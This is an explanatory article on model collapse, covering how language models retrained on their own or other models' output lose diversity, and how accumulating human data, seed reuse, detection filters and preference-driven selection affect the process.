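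Suppose each speaker prefers either "wrung" or "wringed" as the past tense of "wring" and uses the preferred form 75% of the time. Each learner hears one example from the previous speaker and starts with an 80% belief that this speaker prefers "wringed". Hearing "wringed" raises that belief to 92%, while hearing "wrung" lowers it only to 57%. The learner then adopts a preference at random according to that belief. If the first speaker prefers "wrung", the chance of preferring "wringed" is 66% for the second speaker, 78% for the third and about 80% for the fourth. It then stays near 80%, the learners' initial belief, whichever form the first speaker preferred.

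*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) compares this process to Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that alternates between drawing data from a hypothesis and drawing a hypothesis that fits the data. If one speaker's preference follows the prior, Bayes' rule ensures that the next speaker's does too. Otherwise, each round brings the preference closer to the prior.

A chain of learners can lose information quickly when each learner receives little data. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) describes a simple model of language evolution with N possible languages. If the length of training stays fixed, the learners stop learning anything new after on the order of log N × log log N rounds. Longer training preserves more of the original language and slows the process.

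Unlike drift, which makes different runs end with different words, a shared prior pulls all runs in the same direction. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses this pull to infer a language model's prior, running the chain through prompts without retraining the model. It cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, so the theorem is only a rough guide to retraining.

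### Which language goes first

Guo and colleagues tested these ideas with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those continuations. They tracked 50 types of sentence construction. In the Llama runs, the rarest quarter of these types kept 32% of its original entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%.

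Constructions that depend on the surrounding conversation, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after 4.2 generations on average, while basic sentence patterns lasted 8.7. The conversational constructions were also mostly the rarer ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to their function rather than their rarity.

Finite samples alone would remove rare constructions first, so that result doesn't prove that the models prefer some kinds of language. Verbs are better evidence of a preference. In a test set of English verbs, the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87%. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" mostly survived to the tenth. The share of regular forms also rose in German and Turkish. By chance alone, irregular forms would keep their share on average, so consistent losses suggest a bias toward regular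 forms.

The source of that bias is less clear. Guo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with top-p truncation at 0.95 and trained for three passes over the text. Each of these choices can make a model more certain, and lower temperatures sped up the changes. The researchers call the link to iterated learning a structural correspondence rather than a mathematical equivalence.

### The founding experiment

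Shumailov and colleagues tested for collapse in OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They measured its perplexity, which converts average log loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict. On held-out text from WikiText-2, its perplexity was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real training articles.

They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model predict the 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on these predictions, which formed a dataset the same size as the original. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

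When later generations trained on no original data, the models' perplexity on the real test text rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, perplexity stayed between the low 30s and the low 40s. Those runs also used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not account for all of the difference.

Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Discouraging repetition didn't solve the problem and doubled the perplexity.

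This experiment shows that retraining can damage a language model, but it is a poor test of the theory that rare text is lost by chance. The models wrote their text with beam search, which Taori and Hashimoto had already found to be much less stable than sampling. Beam search produces the same continuation every time for a given model and prompt, so rare words disappear because it selects probable text, not by chance. The prompts, however, came from real articles in every generation, which probably slowed the decline.

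### Losses that standard scores miss

Perplexity can improve while a model's predictions narrow. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) retrained GPT-2 on WikiText-2 and tracked both its perplexity on validation text and the entropy of its predictions on a fixed set of text.

| Generation | Entropy of predictions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 |
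| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 |

By the second generation, entropy had fallen by a quarter, but perplexity was lower than at the start. When 10% of the training text was real, perplexity ended at 29.7.

In Zhang's main experiment, on a dataset of simple stories, the planned share of synthetic text rose from 25% in the first generation to 100% in the fourth. If the GPT-2 runs followed the same schedule, the models were still training on plenty of real text when their perplexity improved. Entropy also falls when a model learns something true, so a drop in entropy can't show on its own that a model has begun to collapse. It is still a useful warning sign. In the story experiment, entropy fell below half its starting value in all five runs before perplexity jumped, typically two generations earlier.

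The damage there could be reversed. Zhang trained models from generations 2 to 8 of one run on mixtures that included a little real text. With 10% real text and a full round of training, all of them recovered to a perplexity of about 37 to 41. With 0.5% real text and a quarter as much training, the generation-8 model recovered only to 124, compared with 64 for the generation-2 model.

### Social bias and code

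Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, looked for changes in gender bias. They trained the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions. The model then completed each biography from its first 30 tokens, and they continued training it on the completed biographies. After five rounds, an index of how unequally the model recognized men's and women's professions had risen from 13.2 to 19.4. The existing gap widened for nurses and professors, among other professions.

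Perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 over the same rounds, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training text. It may have fallen only because the synthetic biographies were easier to predict. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 42% to 32%, so the model was getting worse in other ways too.

The first round supports the claim that bias is an early sign, because the index rose to 15.8 while MMLU barely moved. But the pattern was not consistent. In another version, where the model wrote new biographies after seeing three examples, the index peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth.

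Programs are easier to judge than biographies because a test can check whether they work. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) retrained four code models on programs the models had written themselves, for five rounds of 5,000 programs each. The table covers the version without filtering and gives the share of problems solved on a single try in HumanEval+, a test of short programming tasks.

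| Model | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion parameters | 17.1% | 7.3% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2% | 4.3% |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7% | 13.4% |

Every model that Song and colleagues retrained got much worse, whereas the Qwen model that Apple's researchers retrained on its own unchecked solutions improved. The Qwen model was far larger, and the Apple team had tuned the sampling settings. Song and colleagues didn't vary model size or sampling settings, so their results can't show which made the difference. But the results do show that a coding model can lose most of its ability within five rounds, much faster than chance drift would remove common patterns.

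### When the same luck repeats

The theory of drift assumes that every generation draws fresh random samples. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that a common software setting can violate this assumption. The experiments used vLLM, a program for running language models. To pick a token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its random number, and chooses the token with the largest result. A user can fix these random numbers by supplying a seed, the starting value for the random number generator.

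If a script uses the same seed for every prompt in a batch, all the prompts get the same random numbers at a given position. A token with a very small random number is then chosen in many unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes the token more likely. If the script reuses the seed in the next generation, the token gets the same advantage again and is chosen even more often.

Liu and Han separated the two conditions by fine-tuning StableLM-2-1.6B on 2,100 of its own texts per generation, starting from the original model each time. The table shows the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique in the third generation. It started at 0.98 with a shared seed and above 0.99 with separate seeds.

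| | Same seeds every generation | New seeds every generation |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for the whole batch | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| A separate seed for each prompt | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Diversity collapsed only when the whole batch shared a seed and the script reused it. By the third generation, one phrase appeared in every text. When the researchers then gave each prompt its own seed, the phrase still opened 46% of the texts, so the model itself had learned it. Seven models from five families lost diversity in the same way, and separate seeds prevented the loss in all seven.

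Separate seeds didn't prevent every kind of damage. Five of the eight models tested still drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three generations. One of those three produced strings of unrelated words, then strings of punctuation. Because each string was different, its text still scored as diverse on the measure of unique sequences.

Most of these results come from one run per setting, with models of at most 4 billion parameters, and the effect didn't appear at a temperature of 0.7. Liu and Han also found a repeated seed in the code of a published collapse study by Kazdan and colleagues, which used Google's Gemma-2-27B. In one iteration of the released data, three-quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each. This shows that sampling software can turn chance errors into systematic ones, though not how much the repetition affected the study's conclusions.

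### How closely the experiments resemble pretraining

None of these experiments closely resembles the pretraining of a large model. Most fine-tune an existing model on a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of short texts, nearly all generated by the model's immediate predecessor. Pretraining corpora contain trillions of tokens, including a great deal of human writing and the output of many different models. Seddik and colleagues retrained small networks repeatedly with the same architecture and settings, and the networks drifted steadily when trained only on synthetic text. But these networks predicted single characters, and the original data was a small sample of Shakespeare.

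In the experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Liu and Han, every generation starts from the same original model, so changes pass between generations only through the text. This resembles pretraining a new model, which doesn't inherit its predecessor's parameters. However, the original model, unlike one trained from scratch, has already learned from human writing and may restore language that the synthetic text lacks. Song and colleagues, and Proskurina and colleagues in their main runs, instead kept training the same model, which is closer to how a developer might update an existing one.

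The small samples in these experiments exaggerate the role of chance. In a corpus of trillions of tokens, ordinary words and phrases appear so often that drift would take a huge number of generations to remove them. Names, facts and phrases that appear only a few times could still vanish quickly.

Bigger corpora don't protect against systematic errors. If most of the synthetic text came from models sampled at low temperatures, a larger crawl would reproduce the same bias more precisely. Reusing a random seed is unlikely to matter much on the open web, where text comes from many users and programs, but it could matter when a developer generates millions of training documents with a single script.

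## What human text in the mix prevents

In most of the experiments that ended in collapse, researchers discarded the old training text after every generation. Developers have no reason to do that. Much of what people wrote before ChatGPT is still online, and developers keep copies of it.

Researchers compare three ways of building the next corpus. A developer can replace the old text with the latest model's output, or accumulate text by adding that output to everything collected so far. A developer can also accumulate text but train each model on a random subsample of fixed size, which keeps training compute constant.

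### Why keeping old data limits the error

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation in linear regression, where they could calculate the error exactly. Each data point has d numerical inputs, and its label is a weighted sum of them plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T real points. It then generates new labels for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from these labels.

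The first model's expected squared error, leaving out the unpredictable noise, is E₁ = σ²d/(T − d − 1). Under replacement, earlier work had shown that the nth model's error is n × E₁, which grows without limit. Under accumulation, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that it is

E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E₁. The table gives errors as multiples of E₁. The last column is approximate and shows what would happen if people had written all the data.

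| Generation | Replace | Replace, but with ever larger synthetic datasets | Accumulate | Accumulate human data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

When each new batch replaces the old data, a model inherits its predecessor's error and adds all the noise in the latest batch. When batches accumulate instead, the tenth batch is a tenth of the pool, so its noise moves the estimate a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much squared error. These additions shrink fast enough that their total stays bounded, however many batches are added.

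The third column shows that more data isn't enough on its own. Each model there trains on a dataset as large as the accumulated pool, but its immediate predecessor generated all of it. The tenth batch then adds a tenth of E₁ instead of a hundredth, and the total grows slowly but without limit.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the limit to a much wider class of statistical models. The museum sentence behaves similarly. If the developer keeps every example, with eight per generation, the expected chance that two words differ falls from 66% in human text and levels off at 53%. A word in the original eight examples can't disappear, because those examples stay in the pool.

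### Bell curves, subsamples and language models

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the comparison in the settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used to demonstrate collapse. For a bell curve refitted to n new samples per generation, they proved that accumulation keeps the expected variance from vanishing. It settles at

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

of its original value, which is 98.4% for n = 100. The estimated mean also stops drifting. Its expected squared distance from the true mean levels off at 1.6% of the original variance, a level that replacement passes in the second generation.

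They also tested kernel density estimation, which puts a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. On four toy datasets, replacement steadily raised the loss on real data, while accumulation kept it fairly stable. In some cases accumulation lowered the loss, because synthetic points filled gaps between the real ones. With the simplest choice of bump width, however, the loss under accumulation can still grow without limit, though very slowly.

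Subsampling gave results between the other two. Across five tasks, the loss on real data was higher than under full accumulation but usually levelled off. A calculation for word counts suggests that it levels off because each new batch is still a shrinking part of the pool, so the pool drifts very little. The higher loss would come from the sampling error that each model's own subsample adds. With large samples, the expected squared error settles at just under three times the first model's, compared with 1.64 times under full accumulation. A subsample may miss a rare word, but the word stays in the pool and can return in a later subsample.

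For language models, the clearest evidence comes from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each generation, the latest model produced a new dataset as large as the original. When this dataset replaced the earlier data, the loss rose at every model size, and it rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1. By the eighth generation, one of these models wrote the phrase "Grandma's possibilitant". When the new dataset was added to the earlier data instead, the loss stayed level or fell. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, since purely synthetic datasets as large as the accumulated ones still made the models worse.

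Kazdan and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 instruction-following examples. This evidence is weaker because Liu and Han found that the study's code reused a random seed, which may have exaggerated the collapse under replacement.

When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of image models on photographs of faces, the error rose even under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The faces generated under accumulation still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

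The "real" data in the TinyStories experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the protection came from keeping a source that later models couldn't change, not from anything special about human writing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) similarly finds that in networks of models that learn from one another, a model that learns only from stable sources doesn't collapse, even if all its training data are synthetic. A stable source preserves its mistakes too, so the original text has to be good.

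### Retraining near the best model

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied what happens when every generation trains on a fixed proportion of real data. Their model repeatedly trains on one real dataset plus its own latest samples. Each round starts from the previous round's parameters and moves to the nearest optimum.

With unlimited samples, the model that best fits the real data is a fixed point of this process, whatever the share of synthetic data. Bertrand and colleagues proved that retraining returns to that model if the first model starts close enough to it and the share of real data is large enough. With finite samples, the models stay near it with high probability. The proof assumes that the log loss on real data curves upwards around the best model and that this curvature doesn't change too abruptly from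 one data point to another.

In the language of performative prediction, this is repeated risk minimization with the distribution map

D(θ) = (1 − λ)P* + λp_θ,

where p_θ is the model's own distribution, and the best model is performatively stable. Unlike Perdomo and colleagues, Bertrand and colleagues assume strong convexity only near one solution. This is more realistic for neural networks, but their guarantee holds only near that solution.

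For a model with one parameter, a short calculation gives the rate of return. Let A be the curvature of the log loss on human text at the best model, and F the curvature of the loss on the model's own samples. Each round multiplies a small departure from the best model by

λF / ((1 − λ)A + λF).

If the model can match human text exactly, A equals F and the factor is λ, as in Hardt's equation. Even if A and F differ, the factor is below 1 whenever the corpus contains some human text. This suggests that the theorem requires a large share of human text only because of the method of proof, at least when samples are unlimited.

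Bertrand and colleagues also retrained image generators on faces. Image quality declined when they retrained a generator only on its own output, but an even mix of real and generated images gave results about as good as retraining on real images alone.

### How little human text is enough

*The internet is full of AI slop*, a June news article (Caswell, 2026), described research suggesting that even tiny amounts of human data may prevent collapse. The research was probably *Lost in Retraining* (2025), which studies repeated retraining with and without a few data points from an outside source. Models retrained without these points collapse through the same drift as word counts, but outside data can restore what the synthetic data have lost.

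Even one human example per generation can preserve much of a model's diversity, as the museum sentence shows. Suppose each generation trains on 1,000 fresh examples, 999 written by the latest model and one by a person. Random sampling removes about a thousandth of the model's diversity per generation, while the human example closes about two-thousandths of the gap between the model's diversity and that of human text. These effects balance when the model has two-thirds of the human diversity, so the expected chance that two words differ settles at 44% instead of zero. With m human examples per generation, the model keeps about 2m/(2m + 1) of the human diversity, or 95% for m = 10.

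Corpus size has almost no effect on this result, because a larger corpus weakens the drift and the influence of each human example equally. A tiny share of human text can therefore prevent total collapse in a very large corpus.

Mixing in human text does much less to preserve rare text. If a phrase appears in one human example in a million, adding one human example per generation will bring it back about once every million generations. The phrase's average probability stays correct, but the phrase is missing from most generations.

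A small share of human text also gives little protection against systematic errors. When people write one example in 1,000, a small error that recurs in every training run can grow a thousandfold. Low-temperature sampling could therefore do great damage even if the corpus has enough human text to withstand random errors.

Kazdan and colleagues tested whether the number of real examples matters more than their share. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for one generation on many mixtures of real and synthetic examples. The number of real examples, suitably transformed, explained 59% of the variation in loss on real data, and their share explained 34%. Adding about 1,024 synthetic examples helped when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer, but above that number, adding synthetic examples almost always hurt.

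### Generating more text each time

A developer with no human text after the first generation could still limit drift by producing ever larger synthetic datasets. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat retraining as a random walk in which larger samples make each step shorter. When models estimate the mean of a bell curve with variance 1, each generation trained on n samples adds 1/n to the expected squared error. If the number of samples doubles every generation, the total error stays below twice the first model's error.

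Linear growth is slightly too slow, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite limit. Xu and colleagues show that if the estimates have negligible bias, growth in proportion to t^(1+s), where t is the generation, gives the error a finite limit for any s above zero. That limit can still be high, at 2.6 times the first model's error when s = 1 and 11.6 times when s = 0.1.

Biased estimates require even faster growth, and no sample size removes the bias from a low sampling temperature.

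A random walk sometimes moves an estimate closer to the truth, so Xu and colleagues calculated how often synthetic training improves on the original model. If the second model estimates the mean from as many samples as the first, it comes closer to the true mean 35% of the time. With 100 times as many samples, the rate rises to 48%. It cannot exceed 50%, because the second model has no new information about the real data.

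### Flaws that more data can't remove

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about mixing. They also studied linear regression, but their synthetic labels came from the wrong weights. With n data points, many more than the d inputs, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + λ²c²,

where c² is the average squared difference between the true labels and the synthetic ones, leaving out noise. More data reduce the first term but not the second. If a fraction λ of the data pulls the estimate towards the wrong weights, the estimate ends up that fraction of the way there, and squaring the distance gives λ².

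This table uses σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 0.5, a value that Dohmatob and colleagues class as low quality.

| Data points | Real data only | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0150 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.00015 | 0.0051 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.000051 | 0.0050 |

With 10% synthetic data, the error barely improves beyond a million points. Even 1% eventually stops the improvement, as Dohmatob and colleagues emphasize, but at an error 100 times lower. Calling both cases "collapse" hides this difference. Giving the synthetic data less weight in training doesn't solve the problem, because the best weight tends to zero as the dataset grows.

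Log loss has a similar floor. Suppose people use a word 70% of the time and a flawed model uses it 90% of the time. A model that fits a corpus with 10% of this synthetic text will use the word 72% of the time, and its loss on human text will be about 0.001 nats above the minimum. With 1% synthetic text, the excess is about 100 times smaller.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on a mix of short stories from the original dataset and stories generated by another GPT-2 with plain sampling at a temperature of 1. Even a moderate share of synthetic stories made the models improve more slowly as training text was added. The researchers expected the improvement to eventually stop, or at least become very slow, but the experiment demonstrated only the slowdown.

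### Why the results seem to conflict

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare each model with the first one, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data keep reducing the error. Keeping the original data stopped the damage from growing, but after 100 generations of accumulation, the 99 synthetic batches had raised the error to 1.63 times its starting value. The pool was then 100 times its original size, and the same amount of human data would have cut the error to about a hundredth of its starting value.

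The two analyses also make different assumptions about the synthetic data. In the accumulation results, random noise is the only source of error in each model, and every new batch comes from the latest model. Dohmatob and colleagues' main theorem assumes a flaw that stays the same no matter how much data is added. When they used each retrained model to generate the next synthetic batch, with a constant share of real data, the flaw's contribution was multiplied by λ² in each generation. At λ = 0.5, less than 0.1% of it remains after five generations. In their simulations, the error then fell with more data at the normal rate, but it was still higher than when they trained on the real portion alone.

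The web combines these cases. New models replace old ones, but the pages generated by old models stay online with their flaws. Many models may also share a flaw, for instance because developers tend to sample cautiously. Accumulating data can then prevent errors from growing without limit but still leave some error permanently.

Large-scale experiments suggest that the kind of synthetic text matters a lot. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examined a single round of pretraining on synthetic data. Mixing rephrased web text with natural text didn't make models worse at foreseeable scales, and most of the benefits the study found came from rephrasing. Textbook-style text often did harm, even when most of the mixture was natural text. A study of one round can't detect errors that build up over generations, but these results contradict the claim that any synthetic text must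 hurt.

In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues tested repeated rounds of continual pretraining, in which an existing model trains further on a large body of text. Their software, collapsebench, automates the cycle of selecting data, training and generating text. Accuracy fell consistently over the rounds when a high share of the training data was synthetic, and realistic data curation only partly reduced the decline.

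### Rival definitions of collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Three define collapse as a rise in the loss on real data: any rise, a catastrophic rise, or a rise without limit. Four concern the model's output, which might lose its variety, lose its rare items, blur distinct groups together, or include things that never occur in real data. The eighth is a change in how quickly a model improves with more data.

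For the simple cases above, the answer depends on the definition. In this table, the rows about error refer to linear regression, and the rows about variety refer to word counts.

| Definition of collapse | Replace | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Error on real data rises at all | Yes | Yes, by up to 64% |
| Error rises without limit | Yes | No |
| Variety falls to zero | Yes | No |
| Words in the original text disappear | Yes | No |
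| More synthetic data fail to reduce error | Yes | Yes |

Researchers have disagreed about whether the same graph shows collapse because they define the term differently. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an experiment with generated faces in which the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it counted any increase in error as collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who required unlimited growth, took the same curve as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

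Schaeffer and colleagues predict that loss on real data will not rise catastrophically or without limit, but that models will lose some rare text. They assume conditions they consider realistic, including growing datasets and old data that remain available. Several of them also worked on the accumulation studies, so their assessment is not independent, but the prediction fits the evidence on both sides fairly well.

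Their argument about time is less convincing. In the word-count model, the expected number of generations before only one word remains is proportional to the corpus size times the entropy of the original text. They argue that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But drift depends on the number of examples in each context, so text about an obscure subject could lose its variety long before the corpus as a whole did.

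### Detecting and filtering synthetic text

Accumulation doesn't require a developer to know which pages are synthetic. *SynthSentry* argues otherwise, but the π²/6 result applies to a developer who keeps everything and treats it all alike. Detection still matters because a developer who wants to lower λ has to know what to remove.

Detectors miss a lot of synthetic text. Open Pangram, for example, catches 72% of it and wrongly flags 1% of human text. If a developer used it to filter a corpus that is 25% synthetic, it would remove about 19% of the corpus. Nearly all the removed text would be synthetic, and λ, the synthetic share, would fall to 8.6%. In the formula from Dohmatob and colleagues, the permanent error would fall about eightfold if the missed synthetic text were as flawed as the rest. The missed text may well be less flawed, since text that passes for human is harder to detect.

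*SynthSentry* scores whole collections of text instead of single pages. It measures the variety of the vocabulary, how steeply word-sequence frequencies drop from common to rare, and how much three small language models' predictability scores for each document differ. Synthetic text tends to have a narrower vocabulary, fewer rare sequences and smaller differences between the models' scores. The final score is the distance between these measurements and those of text that predates widespread AI writing, adjusted for how much such text normally varies.

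In small tests, the score ranked collections by their level of contamination, even when the text came from a held-out family of models. But a simple cutoff flagged clean text four times as often as intended, and the researchers needed a more careful statistical method to bring the false-alarm rate close to its target. They also had to calibrate the score separately for different kinds of writing, because legal documents, clinical notes and source code are naturally repetitive.

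Removing suspect text also has a downside. In a fine-tuning test, contamination caused no measurable loss of accuracy, so the researchers couldn't tell whether filtering would improve a model. They did find a risk of harm when the filter removed more text than was actually synthetic. If the extra text is mostly repetitive human writing, aggressive filtering will lower λ but also change the human part of the corpus.

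## What happens when people and filters choose the text

Most of the results so far assume that a corpus contains unselected samples of a model's output. On the web, however, people often generate several drafts and post the one they like, platforms promote posts that attract readers, and developers discard most of what they crawl. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each prompt, and users request a larger version of their favourite. JourneyDB, a public dataset of Midjourney images, includes only those larger versions.

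Exact retraining on a model's own unfiltered samples leaves the model unchanged. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved that repeatedly retraining on the outputs users pick leads to a model that produces what they like best, even though the developer only minimizes log loss and never sees a rating.

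### How choosing multiplies probabilities

Ferbach and colleagues assume that the model generates K samples and a user picks one, choosing each sample x with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where the reward r(x) measures how much users like x. The developer then trains the next model on the picks.

Suppose K is large. If pₜ is the current model's distribution, about K × pₜ(x) of the samples are copies of x, with a combined weight of K × pₜ(x) × e^r(x). The combined weight of all the samples is K times the average weight. Dividing one by the other gives the share of picks that are x, and exact training reproduces that share:

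pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × e^r(x) / (average weight of the model's outputs).

Outputs that users like more than average become more common, and the rest become rarer. If there are only two outputs, A and B, and users favour A two to one, each round of retraining doubles the odds of A.

| Generation | Share of A | Average weight | Entropy (bits) | Share of A if users see only two samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
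| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 1.89 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

With two samples the change is slower, because half of the first pairs contain the same output twice and leave the user no choice.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average weight rises in every round by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of the weights, divided by the highest weight. Selection therefore works fastest when users like some outputs much more than others, and it reduces those differences over time. In the limit, only the outputs with the highest reward remain. Outputs that users like equally keep their relative frequencies, so a model could still produce many equally popular outputs, at least until sampling error removes some of them.

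Developers often pursue the same goal explicitly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward to people's preferences and train the model to increase that reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. When K is large, t rounds of picking and retraining give the same result as RLHF with β = 1/t.

The training step hasn't changed, and it still averages zero on unfiltered samples. But in the first round above, A makes up two-thirds of the picks while the model gives it a probability of one-half, so the average step raises that probability. Roe and colleagues found a similar effect with preferences in their experiments, where traits grew much more readily under preference training than under ordinary log loss.

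Selection can also make a rare output common, unlike sampling at a low temperature, which favours whatever was already common. If A starts at 1% and users favour it two to one, its share reaches 56% after seven rounds and 91% after ten.

Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes and cats. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500, using a classifier's scores in place of users' choices. When the score was the probability that the image showed an airplane, the generator was producing almost only airplanes within ten rounds. They then scored images by the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven.

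### What human text changes

Mixing in human text makes the human distribution the only stable point when there is no selection. Selection moves the stable point, though human text still usually prevents total collapse. The next table shows where the two-output example settles when users choose from many samples and their picks make up a fraction λ of the corpus.

| Synthetic share λ | People write A 50% of the time | People write A 1% of the time |
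|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 64% | 7% |
| 90% | 91% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The jump in the last column occurs because selection nearly doubles A's share of the synthetic text while A is rare, and mixing then multiplies that share by λ. If 2λ is above 1, A's share keeps growing until A is common, no matter how rarely people write it. A strong preference can therefore outweigh the human text in a corpus when most of the text is synthetic.

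Ferbach and colleagues proved that the human distribution is stable under selection only if users like everything in it equally. They also proved a limit on how far the model can move if the synthetic share of the corpus is below 1/K, where K is the number of samples users choose among. For example, if users choose among four samples and 10% of the corpus is synthetic, no output can become more than 1.5 times as common as in human text. In their image experiment, a corpus that was one-third synthetic kept the ten classes roughly balanced, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

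### Popular text and predictable text

Selection favours popular text, which need not be easy to predict. Suppose readers of the museum sentence prefer the rare word "dusk" two to one over each of the others. After one round of selection from many samples, the entropy of the model's text rises from 1.75 to 1.84 bits, because "dusk" has become as common as "ten". Entropy falls only later, once "dusk" has overtaken the other words. After ten rounds the model writes "dusk" 99% of the time, so its text is very predictable, but readers' taste determined which word became dominant.

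Popular text is also predictable when the people and filters choosing it favour text to which a language model gives a high probability. In the extreme case, each output is weighted by the probability that the current model gives it. The next model's probabilities are then proportional to the squares of the current ones, the same result as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Selecting text this way rewards predictability directly, whereas selecting whole models by their loss does so only if each model has its own series of corpora.

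*CCNet* (2019) trained language models on Wikipedia and used them to score web pages by perplexity, which is low for predictable text. Journalism and other well-written pages scored well. Blog comments that read like speech and forums full of specialist jargon scored badly, even when the text was good, because their vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's. The project therefore sorted pages into three equal groups instead of deleting the worst. Low perplexity is also a poor guide to other qualities. *What's in the Box?* (2021) found that a perplexity filter removed many sexually explicit pages but missed much of the hate speech.

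Perplexity filters don't always keep the most predictable text. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes a common version that removes outliers. According to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), developers may keep pages with low, medium or high perplexity, depending on what works best.

A filter that favours text with low perplexity would probably raise the synthetic share. *MAGE* (2023) found that machine-written text had notably lower perplexity on average than human text. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), GPT-2's perplexity averaged 30.2 on machine text and 40.0 on human text, although the scores overlapped a great deal. The same machine text was slightly harder to compress with gzip, which suggests that gzip misses regularities a language model can exploit. If a filter kept 60% of model-written pages and 40% of human ones, a synthetic share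 of 20% would rise to 27%.

Many newer filters use a trained classifier instead, but language models often influence what the classifier looks for. According to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), the filter for the DCLM corpus learned to treat model-generated instructions as good text and raw web pages as bad text. The FineWeb-Edu filter learned from quality scores assigned by Llama 3. Such filters could favour text that resembles a model's output even though they don't measure predictability. They don't seem to keep synthetic text out, either. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated YouTube comments with language models and found that the comments survived the kind of filtering developers use for pretraining.

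A filter that scores pages with a fixed model, such as one trained on Wikipedia, pulls every generation towards text to which that model assigns high probability. If developers instead scored pages with their latest model each time, the loop would come closer to the squaring rule, which strengthens a model's existing tendencies.

### Selecting correct answers

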